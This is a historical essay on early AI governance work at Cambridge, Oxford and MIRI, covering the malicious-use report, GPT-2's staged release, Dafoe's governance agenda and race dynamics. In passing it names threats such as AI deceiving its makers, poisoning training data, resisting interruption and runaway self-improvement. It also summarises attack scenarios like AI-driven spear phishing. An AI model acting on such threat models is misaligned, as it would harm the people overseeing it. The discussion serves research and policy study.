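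The length of the grant mattered almost as much as its size. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected it to pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts and stressed that the money would last ten years. Funding of that length reduced the risk a young academic takes by specialising in a subject that may have no jobs in three years' time.

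Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophes and superintelligence, while the Leverhulme Centre would keep long-term AI safety at its core but also study current and near-term problems, such as weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The Leverhulme Centre's later programmes included work on making algorithms transparent and on the effects of AI on democracy.

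Researchers had practical reasons to study these subjects together. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons, so researchers could learn how states negotiate over AI without waiting for superintelligence. A computer scientist who thought superintelligence was science fiction might still join a project on responsible development. Stephen Cave, who directed the centre after it opened in 2016, later wrote an article with Ó hÉigeartaigh called "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI".

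Such a broad remit risks letting urgent problems push out distant ones, because officials and journalists ask about the urgent ones. Some lessons from urgent problems also don't apply to distant ones. For example, rules that make a company explain why its software refused somebody a loan would do little to control a system that could deceive its makers.

### The workshop on malicious use

On 19 and 20 February 2017, FHI, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre organised a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", chaired by Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the results as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with some funding from the Future of Life Institute.

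The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on little-studied risks. Participants then split into groups to imagine attacks and then consider defences. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the second day a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others drafted the report and sent it to all attendees and to outside experts.

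The University of Cambridge presents the report as an example of "structured expert elicitation", a way of consulting experts when data are scarce while controlling for their biases. Brundage and colleagues describe talks, discussions and a vote but no procedure for controlling bias, so their findings are better understood as the considered opinions of a well-informed group.

The 36 listed participants included lawyers, specialists in drones and computer security, and staff of Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was listed as a government official or member of MIRI. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. Seven gave FHI as an affiliation, four CSER and three OpenAI. The 26 also included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013.

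*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only deliberate harm using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers who neglect safety. It called these threats important, but omitting them meant officials could read the report without first accepting any of Bostrom's views about superintelligence.

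### Cheaper attacks and new ones

Criminals usually have to choose between attacking many people and attacking them effectively. Ordinary phishing, which uses fraudulent emails to obtain passwords or money, costs almost nothing per message but rarely works. Spear phishing works better because the attacker studies the victim and pretends to be a friend or colleague, but this takes skilled labour. If AI could do the research and write the messages, an attacker could send personalised messages to thousands of people, even in a language the attacker did not speak.

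Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to three kinds of security:

| Security | Existing attacks that AI could make cheaper | New attacks that AI could make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Spear phishing, searching software for flaws | Imitating a particular person's voice, corrupting the data from which an AI system learns |
| Physical | Attacks with drones | Directing thousands of tiny drones at once, making self-driving cars crash |
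| Political | Surveillance, targeted propaganda, faked videos | Manipulating people by analysing their moods and beliefs |

AI could also change who is willing to attack. Someone who sends an autonomous drone to kill a person does not have to be present or look at the victim, and may be harder to identify.

The report illustrates the digital threat with a story about Jackie, who manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees against hacking. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. She sees an advertisement for a sale of train sets and opens the brochure, which infects her computer. The computer then sends the robot's password to criminals, who get it without hacking the robot itself.

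*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Defenders also use AI, in spam filters and malware detectors, and large organisations can afford to protect themselves, which makes the most destructive attacks the least likely. Small businesses, poor countries and ordinary people would probably depend on big technology companies for protection, which would make those companies more powerful. The paper predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be harder than protecting computers from hacking. It expressed particular concern about authoritarian states, which could use AI to search the surveillance data they already collect but cannot afford to examine.

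### What the report recommended

The four main recommendations were fairly general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and, when they foresee it, warn the people it would affect. AI developers should borrow good practices from fields such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including national security experts, businesses and the public.

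Participants had worried about a cycle in which officials who did not understand AI wrote bad rules, and researchers who feared bad rules avoided the subject, leaving officials as ignorant as before. For the same reason, the paper recommended that policymakers not obstruct research unless the benefits justified it.

The report's more specific proposals were mostly questions for further study. One suggestion was "red teaming", in which an organisation asks experts to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Another question was whether governments should monitor the hardware, data and talent that go into AI. Attempts to control encryption through export rules served as a warning, because encryption, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses.

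The paper's proposals on publication later attracted the most attention. AI researchers normally published their methods and often their code. The paper asked whether they should sometimes assess the risks first and delay or withhold a result. It also suggested that developers could let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the system itself, or share sensitive work only with trusted organisations. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker before they tell the public, so that the maker has time to fix it.

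Bostrom had asked two years earlier whether openness would make a race to superintelligence more dangerous. The 2018 report gave a reason for caution about openness, the risk of misuse, that applied to much weaker systems. But it warned that a company might claim to fear misuse when it really wanted to keep a commercial advantage, and it asked anyone who published less to explain why in public. It also argued that secrecy would not be enough, since some developers would not cooperate and a determined state could steal the code.

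### Reactions in the press

Some journalists found the report alarmist. Simonite called it a "sometimes lurid laundry list" in the *Wired* article *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* (2018). The Guardian's comment piece *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) opened with one of the report's stories, in which a robot cleaner enters Germany's finance ministry, recognises the minister and detonates a bomb.

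Brundage and colleagues had said that such scenarios were illustrations and that some might not be technically possible within five years, but an assassination by a cleaning robot was likely to attract more attention than that caveat. The University of Cambridge encouraged a dramatic reading by publicising the report as a "clarion call" about a "clear and present danger". It also spoke of growing crime over the next decade, although the report mostly covered only the next five years.

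Some of the threats were already real. While the authors were writing, people began putting other people's faces into pornographic videos, which became known as deepfakes. Reddit and other websites tried to suppress them, and the authors thought this had probably slowed their spread a little.

The university cites as evidence of the report's influence a single footnote each from a House of Lords committee on AI and a partnership led by two American government agencies. These footnotes show that officials knew of the report, but not that it changed their minds. The report had a more substantial effect through a series of workshops on propaganda and disinformation, which CSER organised with the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's science laboratory.

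### Did it change what OpenAI published?

The university's most striking claim concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It learned to predict the next word of a text and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI withheld the full version at first because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or post abuse automatically.

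OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version of 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI said in its August report, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, that evidence of misuse could still change its plans for the largest model. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had found no malicious use by November.

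The University of Cambridge says that OpenAI delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The claim is plausible because three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI dates its research on misuse to its early work on the malicious use of AI. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, named the report and OpenAI's charter among the few guidelines that accepted limited release.

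But OpenAI could have found the idea elsewhere. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that the term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security. CSER may still have influenced OpenAI, because the report recommended borrowing from computer security. Or OpenAI's staff may have brought the idea to the report.

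The supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belongs to, and not from OpenAI, so it does not settle the matter. The evidence shows only that OpenAI's staff helped write a report that recommended considering such delays, and that OpenAI tried one a year later. No available evidence shows that OpenAI would have acted differently without CSER.

The university also claims that the decision changed behaviour across the AI community. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a less clear result. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, but many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check. Several people reproduced the model wholly or partly. One of them, Connor Leahy, planned to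 release his version in defiance of OpenAI but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. By the end of 2019 researchers still had no firm rules about what to publish. CSER's researchers later helped the Partnership on AI develop some.

### The language of a race

In 2017 China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Politicians and journalists increasingly described AI as a race. In February 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that this language could be dangerous even if nobody was racing.

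Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race, of actually having one, and of one side winning it. Talk of a race can make caution look like weakness and turn foreign researchers into opponents, which makes it harder to discuss safety openly. If a real race follows, competitors have reasons to neglect safety and governance, and conflict becomes more likely. If one side then wins, it may gain more power than any one group should have. They wanted researchers to help present AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

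The Oxford race model suggests how words could have this effect, because its teams take more risks when they have more to lose from a rival's success. Politicians who portray a rival's success as disastrous could therefore make a disaster more likely, even if the technology and the number of competitors stay the same.

States also compete for reasons that have little to do with language, such as money and military power, which weakens the argument. A government that expects its rival to build better weapons will not feel safe just because researchers have stopped saying "race". People who warn against a race also have to talk about one, as FHI did when it named its paper "Racing to the Precipice". Ó hÉigeartaigh faced a similar difficulty, because the report on malicious use that he co-wrote recommended involving national security experts, who are among the people most likely to think in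 terms of rival powers.

### CSER and governments

The main evidence for CSER's influence on governments is the university's own case study, and the support it offers varies a good deal.

The best-supported example of CSER's influence is the British parliamentary group for future generations, which its researchers set up. The group's coordinator said it would not exist without CSER's research. The group held five events on managing technological risks, and CSER researchers later advised Lord Bird, one of its chairs, on a draft law to protect future generations. But such groups are informal and cannot make law, and this one dealt with the future in general, including AI.

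CSER's researchers also contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 and attended meetings on the treaty that bans biological weapons. The case study does not explain what they contributed to the autonomous weapons talks. It claims that CSER had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's later white paper on AI, through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group. The evidence it lists is a copy of CSER's advice, which does not show that the Commission followed it.

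CSER worked on a wider range of subjects than Oxford's AI researchers did. One of its most prominent early successes was on climate change. In May 2014 its chair, Partha Dasgupta, helped to organise a workshop at the Vatican and urged the Pope to speak about the subject, a year before the Pope published a letter on it. Working on more subjects gave CSER more reasons to meet officials, but it also had to divide its researchers' time among AI, climate change and disease.

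The two universities also tended to work differently. Oxford's best-known early contributions were Bostrom's book, a mathematical model and papers that followed an argument to its conclusion. CSER relied more on bringing experts together and had organised more than 35 workshops by the time of its case study. Workshops produce conclusions that many people can accept, and participants may take these back to their own organisations, as OpenAI's staff perhaps did. One or two authors can take an argument further because they do not need anyone else to agree.

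CSER helped found and run a parliamentary group, which brought it closer to day-to-day politics than testimony and seminars brought Oxford. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, because the same people often worked for both. Cambridge claims to have inspired Finland's government to commission *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a 2017 report from the Oxford-based Global Priorities Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped establish that project while at FHI and was running CSER when the report appeared, so both universities could reasonably claim some credit.

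## Oxford's Governance of AI Program, 2016 to 2018

In 2017 the research centre that FHI shared with Cambridge grew into an Oxford team, the Governance of AI Program. Its director was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale who had studied why states go to war.

According to Sandberg, FHI started the program because its researchers increasingly thought that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since getting people to develop and use AI safely was an entirely separate set of problems. The 2013 race model had already supported the same conclusion.

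Dafoe gave another reason in a 2017 talk. He said a technical solution might let one person who knows what they want build a machine that pursues it, but it would not show how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, or what they ought to want.

### When the program began

Sources disagree about when the program began, partly because Dafoe helped build it while he still worked at Yale and partly because it soon changed its name. Miles Brundage joined FHI in July 2016, and a Global Politics of AI Research Group began at Yale the same year. GovAI, the independent organisation that the Oxford team later became, counts the Yale group and the 2017 program as its predecessors and dates its founding to 2018. Sandberg treats the program and GovAI as one continuous team, so he dates its start to 2017.

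Sandberg also says that Dafoe joined FHI in 2017. But the host of Dafoe's talk that year introduced him as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at FHI, where he was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group". By May 2018 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford, according to *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He probably began leading the Oxford work in 2017 and left his Yale post some months later.

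The title page of the program's research agenda dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. Sandberg says it was published in 2017 but cites the 2018 text, while GovAI gives 2018. People were already using the draft in September 2017, when a colleague quoted it, but Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the agenda was still "in the works". 2018 is therefore the better publication date.

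In the same interview, published on 18 May 2018, Dafoe called his team the Center for the Governance of AI, so the new name was in use by then. The change was gradual, and the August agenda has the new name on its title page but the old one in a footnote.

### Dafoe's case for AI strategy

Dafoe gave his 2017 talk in Boston at a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He began with war, noting that the most common wars kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people but that the two world wars caused most of the deaths. He extended this pattern to wars that have not happened and concluded that most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more.

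He then counted people not yet born. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives. On these figures, lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would save about 1,000 lives on average. Dafoe told his audience not to take the numbers too seriously. Nobody can measure such a small effect, or even be sure that a policy has lowered the risk rather than raised it.

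For AI, he relied on a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. He said that to reduce this risk, computer scientists and mathematicians could work on AI safety, and people with almost any other skill could work on AI strategy.

Dafoe linked the two by conjecturing that developers might find it fairly easy to make an AI safe if they had the finished system and enough time to test it, much as drug companies test a new drug. Without that time, it might be almost impossible. If so, safety would depend largely on preventing a race.

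Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that developers must care about safety from the beginning. If he was right, extra time at the end would not help much. Dafoe treated this as an open question in *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine-learning conference. Developers might be able to do safety work alongside everything else, or only at the start, when they choose a design, or only at the end, when they test it. The answer would determine when an agreement to slow down would be most useful.

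One person in Boston asked why anyone should build advanced AI if it had a 5% chance of causing extinction. Dafoe replied that it might also cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible.

Dafoe was a little more hopeful about politicians than Yudkowsky had been. When an interviewer asked President Obama about superintelligence, Obama hesitated before answering that his advisers did not consider it a pressing concern. Dafoe took the hesitation as a sign that Obama had thought seriously about the question. This is weak evidence, and Dafoe expected many other people in government to dismiss the subject.

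### Why Flynn told most people to wait

Carrick Flynn (2017) warned on 27 September, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, that most effective altruists who wanted to work on AI policy, even the extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for the time being. By then, Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme.

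He thought the field lacked people who could do what he called disentanglement research. According to the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, he defined this as sorting out ideas in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, where researchers have not yet settled on the main concepts, questions and methods. One of his examples was whether it would be better for one project or several to develop advanced AI. The answer depends on how difficult safety is, how quickly AI improves and who is likely to be ahead, all of which are also uncertain.

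Flynn thought Bostrom was excellent at this kind of research but could not explain how Bostrom did it. Flynn had tried it himself without success, and the only way he knew to identify a talented newcomer was to look for past successes. FHI therefore could not solve the problem just by advertising more jobs.

Flynn expected progress in stages. Disentanglement would produce questions that ordinary researchers could answer, and their answers would lead to policy recommendations that many people could help carry out. Until then, he wanted to put most concrete policy work on hold. He did not know, for example, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A mistake might be hard to undo, because it is difficult to pass the opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

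The institutions also had trouble taking on new people. FHI alone needed to fill four administrative and management jobs within a few months. Flynn invited applications from experienced managers and from specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations, law and forecasting. He advised everyone else to build careers in influential places, especially the US federal government, and to be ready to act at short notice.

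Three months earlier, in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) had promoted a careers guide by Brundage. Flynn recommended much the same guide, although the title suggests the opposite of his message. He agreed that the field needed people and disagreed only with the idea that most of them could start at once.

The weak point of Flynn's argument is that governments were not waiting. If early decisions are hard to reverse, staying silent leaves them to people who may know even less. Readers also found his key term, "disentanglement", hard to apply. One, in *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin*, thought Flynn was broadly correct but asked for a simple example. Flynn later marked his post as no longer endorsed.

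### From AI strategy to AI governance

Flynn told his readers to expect a broad research agenda that might move the field forward. That agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), appeared the following August. It defined the AI governance problem as one of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" so that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. By "advanced," Dafoe meant substantially more capable and dangerous than the systems of 2018, though not necessarily able to do everything a person can.

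The field was called AI strategy before it was called AI governance. Flynn had defined AI strategy as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition" to advanced AI, and had listed its political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. Dafoe used the same phrase and the same list to define AI governance. In the 2017 draft that Flynn quoted, governance was one of four parts of AI strategy, alongside the technical landscape, AI politics and AI policy. By 2018, AI governance was the name of the whole field, the part formerly called governance had become "AI ideal governance", and AI policy was no longer a separate part.

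Dafoe's definition of the problem combines governance with the good results it should produce. He later separated the two in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), describing governance as the processes through which people make and carry out decisions, and good governance as processes that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. The later definition is clearer, since a country can have many rules about AI and still govern it badly.

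Dafoe explained the urgency by imagining a leading laboratory that expected to achieve superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy after another 6 to 24 months of intense effort. Its managers would want to know which abilities would come first, how long it would take to make the system safe, and how to stop companies and countries from racing. He wanted researchers to have answers before anyone was in that position.

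He described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Governments could use surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- AI could cause a war between great powers, perhaps by giving whoever attacks first a large advantage.
- Developers could build superhuman AI that does not share human values.
- Competition could force people to keep sacrificing what they value in order to stay powerful.

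Technical alignment research directly addresses only AI that does not share human values. The other disasters could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, so they are a better argument for a governance program than the race model is.

Dafoe also made the bolder claim that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. Yudkowsky's local strategy of 2008 had assumed nearly the opposite, that one careful group might succeed even if the world's institutions failed. Dafoe's claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in Boston that stopping the development of superhuman AI was infeasible. If nobody could make such AI safe, institutions could prevent a disaster only by stopping its development.

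### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters, which he compared to the tasks involved in building a city.

| Cluster | Comparison with a city | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Will many new abilities arrive at once? How much does safety cost? |
| AI politics | Conflicts among developers, residents and businesses | What could start an international race? When would a state take control of AI research? |
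| AI ideal governance | The master plan | What do different groups want from AI? Who should make which decisions, and by what voting rules? |

He began the technical landscape with the question of sudden progress, because studying the order in which abilities arrive would be of little use if most of them arrived together. Progress can jump when it needs several things at once. Suppose it equals the smallest of three inputs, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. If *Y* and *Z* are already 1 but *X* is 0, progress is 0, and a discovery that raises *X* to 1 takes progress straight to 1. This could happen if a large stock of computers already existed when someone discovered a better algorithm.

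Dafoe wanted researchers to measure these inputs and try to predict progress from them. He cited an estimate by OpenAI researchers that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled every three and a half months for five years. Computing power per dollar was doubling only every three to five years, so developers must have been spending far more on training. Rising costs weakened Yudkowsky's objection to regulating computers, since few organisations could afford the largest projects.

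### Where technical safety belongs

Dafoe divided all the work needed for beneficial AI into two categories without overlap, AI safety and AI governance. AI safety concerned how people build a system, while AI governance concerned the institutions around those people and whether developers have the incentives, time, training and support to build and use AI for everyone's benefit.

He nevertheless gave safety a long section in the technical landscape, because governance researchers need to know how hard safety is to achieve. He asked them to study the "safety production function", or how much safety developers get from a given amount of money, time, talent or computing power. Some people guessed that preventing a catastrophe would cost 1% to 10% as much as building the system, and others guessed 10% to 100%. The most pessimistic thought it would cost more than the system itself, and compared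 the task to landing on the Moon without a test launch.

The cost of safety affects how much governments have to do. Existing institutions may be able to cope if safety is cheap and a slightly better system brings little extra profit or power. If safety is expensive and small advantages are very valuable, Dafoe thought the world might need much more extreme measures. Even at a moderate cost, people disagreed about whether companies would pay willingly, pay only after a few accidents, or find reasons not to.

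The two fields overlapped more than Dafoe's categories suggest. He asked whether outsiders could check that a developer had made a system safe, and whether they could do so without learning its technical secrets. An agreement between rivals might depend on such checks, which people with technical skills would have to invent. This work later became part of technical AI governance. Dafoe also consulted people in both fields, and thanked Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, among others, for their help.

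### Politics at home and between states

In domestic politics, Dafoe was especially worried about how AI could strengthen dictators. A ruler who wants to crush a protest usually needs soldiers willing to fire on the crowd, but autonomous weapons would remove this need. AI could also help democracies, for instance by advising citizens on political questions.

He recommended studying public opinion because it can change policy quickly and against a government's wishes. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress in rocketry before Sputnik was launched in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant. The public disagreed, and within months the government reorganised its technology policy and created the agency now called DARPA. Yudkowsky and his guests had argued in 2013 about whether politicians could understand AI, but politicians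 may also act because voters are frightened.

Between states, Dafoe thought an agreement on advanced AI would be more likely if:

- both sides see large gains from cooperating
- they trust each other
- they agree on what counts as compliance
- each can check what the other is doing
- neither would be in great danger if the other cheated
- neither has much to gain by cheating.

He judged AI worse than other subjects on the last four conditions, but possibly better on gains and trust. He thought trust might be better because relations between China and the West were more cooperative than those between rivals in earlier arms races. Donald Trump's trade war with China, which he mentioned elsewhere in the agenda, already made that cooperation doubtful.

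Dafoe compared four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth trying. A stronger one would also check compliance and authorise countries to punish violations. A third could enforce the rules itself. The most powerful would have a monopoly on developing the dangerous technology, as American planners had proposed for atomic energy.

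Yudkowsky had already contrasted AI with nuclear materials, and Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris two further reasons why AI would be harder to control. Some steps in producing nuclear material make sense only for a country considering a bomb, whereas an AI system built for a harmless task may also be useful for a dangerous one. Countries also have much stronger economic reasons to build AI.

### What would people build if they cooperated?

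Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his agenda and among people working on the subject. He thought it important because countries are more likely to cooperate if they can picture an outcome they would all accept. Like Bostrom, he thought a promise to share the wealth from AI would be easiest to obtain before anyone knew who would have it.

Dafoe also returned to a conflict that his paper with Bostrom and Flynn had left open, which was that security might require powers that would endanger freedoms. He listed familiar protections, such as elections, independent courts and the division of power, and asked which arrangement would restrict freedom least. He advised AI researchers to recruit political scientists instead of trying to "reinvent good governance" themselves.

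The agenda partly solved Flynn's problem. Dafoe broke a vague subject into many smaller questions that a political scientist or economist could recognise. However, he deliberately did not say which were most important, and advised researchers to choose according to their skills and interests.

### Ding's report and other early research

When Dafoe presented his work at Yale, somebody asked how he could be empirical about the future. He admitted it was difficult, and told his Boston audience that political science did not fully support such research. He kept trying to interest political scientists, and presented the agenda at a seminar of Oxford's politics department on 18 October 2018, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Governance* (2018). His team also studied some things that already existed.

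Dafoe wanted researchers to compare the computing power, talent, data and money of each important country and company. He considered China relatively poorly understood and potentially pivotal, and cited Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which FHI published in March 2018, as an overview. The report covered China's strategy for leading the world in AI, including the country's actual capabilities. Sandberg says it debunked several widespread misconceptions about competition between the United States and China.

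Ding's subject was much easier to study than the questions Flynn had called entangled. A researcher can compare China's plans with its capabilities without first deciding whether the world would be safer with one AI project or several, though the findings could help someone else answer that question.

The Oxford model had suggested that better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. But in 2018, politicians and journalists often held strong beliefs about rival countries based on weak evidence, rather than simply lacking information. A government that overestimates its rival may start racing unnecessarily.

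Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris an example of how such beliefs spread. Putin made his much-quoted remark about AI and ruling the world while commenting on students' science projects at a televised event. He added that Russia would share its AI with the world, but that got much less media attention.

Sandberg also counts a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, Dafoe and others among FHI's important work. In his agenda, Dafoe cited the survey's estimate of a roughly 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within a decade, and a 25% chance within two. He cautioned that AI researchers are not experts at forecasting. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. A separate group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to Dafoe's conference slides, the median respondent in that group thought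 a 10% chance was 50 years away, not ten. The results show that many researchers took the possibility seriously, but they cannot support a precise forecast.

Other researchers at FHI studied possible tools for agreements. Ben Garfinkel reviewed new forms of cryptography, some of which might let investigators search data for evidence of a crime without seeing the rest of it. Members of the team also contributed to the report on malicious use and the paper on policy for superintelligence. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI (2018) listed Dafoe's agenda first among its research and described the field as still "in its infancy".

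### The grants and the departure from Oxford

Open Philanthropy granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 to FHI, rather than to the program itself. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg describes the funding as unrestricted, and in these years FHI also expanded into biological risks and added a two-year scheme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding in its annual report.

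By May 2018 Dafoe's team had almost a dozen people, and it eventually became FHI's largest. But it needed the faculty's permission to hire, and in 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI had to read and write 308 emails to gain access to one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. One of FHI's administrators used that number to define a unit of bureaucracy called "the Oxford".

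In 2021 the team left the university and became an independent non-profit organisation. According to Sandberg, it left to escape these restrictions. Flynn had wanted people in AI policy to be able to mobilise at short notice, which is hard for a group that cannot recruit.

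## MIRI and policy, from 2015 to its reversal in 2024

Nate Soares took over MIRI in June 2015, while Oxford and Cambridge were preparing their joint centre for AI policy. Ten days later he answered questions online from effective altruists. When one asked which neglected part of reducing existential risk most needed someone to work on it, Soares (2015), in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, chose policy and international coordination. He said that besides working out how to build an aligned AI, people had to make sure that someone built one, which would be much harder during an international arms race.

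Soares expected to think much more about global coordination in his new job than he had as a researcher. But MIRI didn't hire anyone to work on coordination. It had three researchers at the time, and over the next two years it looked for more mathematicians and then for software engineers.

### Why Soares kept MIRI on technical research

Soares saw few ways to avoid disaster, and they fell into two groups. In the first, somebody builds an aligned AGI powerful enough to safely stop misaligned systems from improving themselves out of control. In the second, countries cooperate on a very large scale, and humanity could then develop AI slowly and carefully, or put it off and copy human minds into computers instead. Soares thought both would be hard to achieve. He called the first "slightly more promising", but he strongly supported anyone trying to improve the chances of the second.

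Soares's main reason was that people seemed much better at making technical progress in a new field than at changing society on purpose. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had provided a theory of computing, Claude Shannon a theory of information and Andrei Kolmogorov a theory of probability. But these are all famous successes, and Soares didn't count the mathematicians who tried to found a field and failed. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that history books mislead people about political movements in the same way. Soares said he would like to see someone test his claim with numbers.

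When another reader asked whether MIRI's research might help people build dangerous AI sooner, Soares accepted that it might. He thought, for example, that a good theory of how to reason about mathematical facts before anyone has worked them out would quite likely bring advanced AI closer. But he preferred ten years of work on solid foundations to twenty years in which developers spent nineteen on improvised methods and one on patching them. He believed humanity was heading for disaster by default, so faster progress would mostly bring the disaster sooner rather than cause one that people could otherwise have avoided.

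This argument depends on how likely governments are to cooperate. Losing ten years matters little if they have almost no chance of cooperating, but if they have a fair chance, they might need that time to negotiate. Soares thought coordination was only slightly less promising than technical work, so the lost time should have worried him more than it seems to have.

MIRI soon had some evidence that its mathematical research was going well. In 2015, Soares had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. By October 2016, when MIRI held another question session (MIRI 2016), his colleague Scott Garrabrant had devised "logical induction", a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or disproves them. Soares counted this as progress on two or perhaps three of the five problems. The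 computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the result was important, although Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it.

### Advice to the White House

MIRI departed most clearly from technical research in 2016, when it advised the US government. The *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), set a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words for responses. The White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports 161 responses, and MIRI's staff wrote two of them.

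Soares wrote MIRI's main response. He spent most of it explaining why advanced AI might be hard to control and recommending technical research, which he considered the best tool available for now. Only the last three paragraphs concern coordination. In them he advised against broad regulation and wrote that any policy on the social effects of AI should first make sure people deploy powerful systems carefully and not "in fear or haste".

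Andrew Critch, also of MIRI, sent a separate response. He wanted AI researchers to learn a "security mindset", the habit of searching creatively for ways a system could fail. He thought they had too little of it because in machine learning it is often quicker to build something and see what happens.

Oxford's advice was not obviously more political. MIRI published extracts from several responses, and in the one from Bostrom, FHI recommends four topics for technical research:

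- how to supervise a learning system when feedback is rare
- how to build a system that does not resist interruption
- how to stop a system from satisfying its instructions in a destructive way
- how to infer what people want from their behaviour.

In the extract from Cambridge, Huw Price recalls I. J. Good's joke that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, but nobody knew whether that value would be positive or negative. The Future of Life Institute asked for more research funding. MIRI chose passages about safety, so the full responses may have dealt more with institutions, but the extracts suggest that in 2016 all these groups mainly wanted the government to fund research.

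The government concluded in its report that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because it should do almost the same things in the near future whether or not the worries were justified. MIRI described the report's recommendations on AGI as "reasonable". Less than eight years later, MIRI was asking governments to stop the development of such systems.

### How MIRI expected people to use its results

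During the October 2016 session, somebody asked whether MIRI, if it found a way to build safe AI, would send the method to every developer, build an AI itself, or ask a government to make the method compulsory. MIRI replied that a law requiring everyone to build AGI in a certain way did not seem feasible. It said it had good relationships with many of the leading AI teams and considered most of them fairly careful about safety. Since AI scientists "tend to be reasonable people", it expected them to adopt tools that clearly worked.

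This may be true of tools that barely slow developers down. But Oxford's race model shows how reasonable people might reject a tool that does. MIRI's answer also included a partial solution. Ideally, it said, the world would coordinate on creating AGI, perhaps through a single joint project, and then only one team would have to adopt the tools. MIRI did not say how to reach such an agreement.

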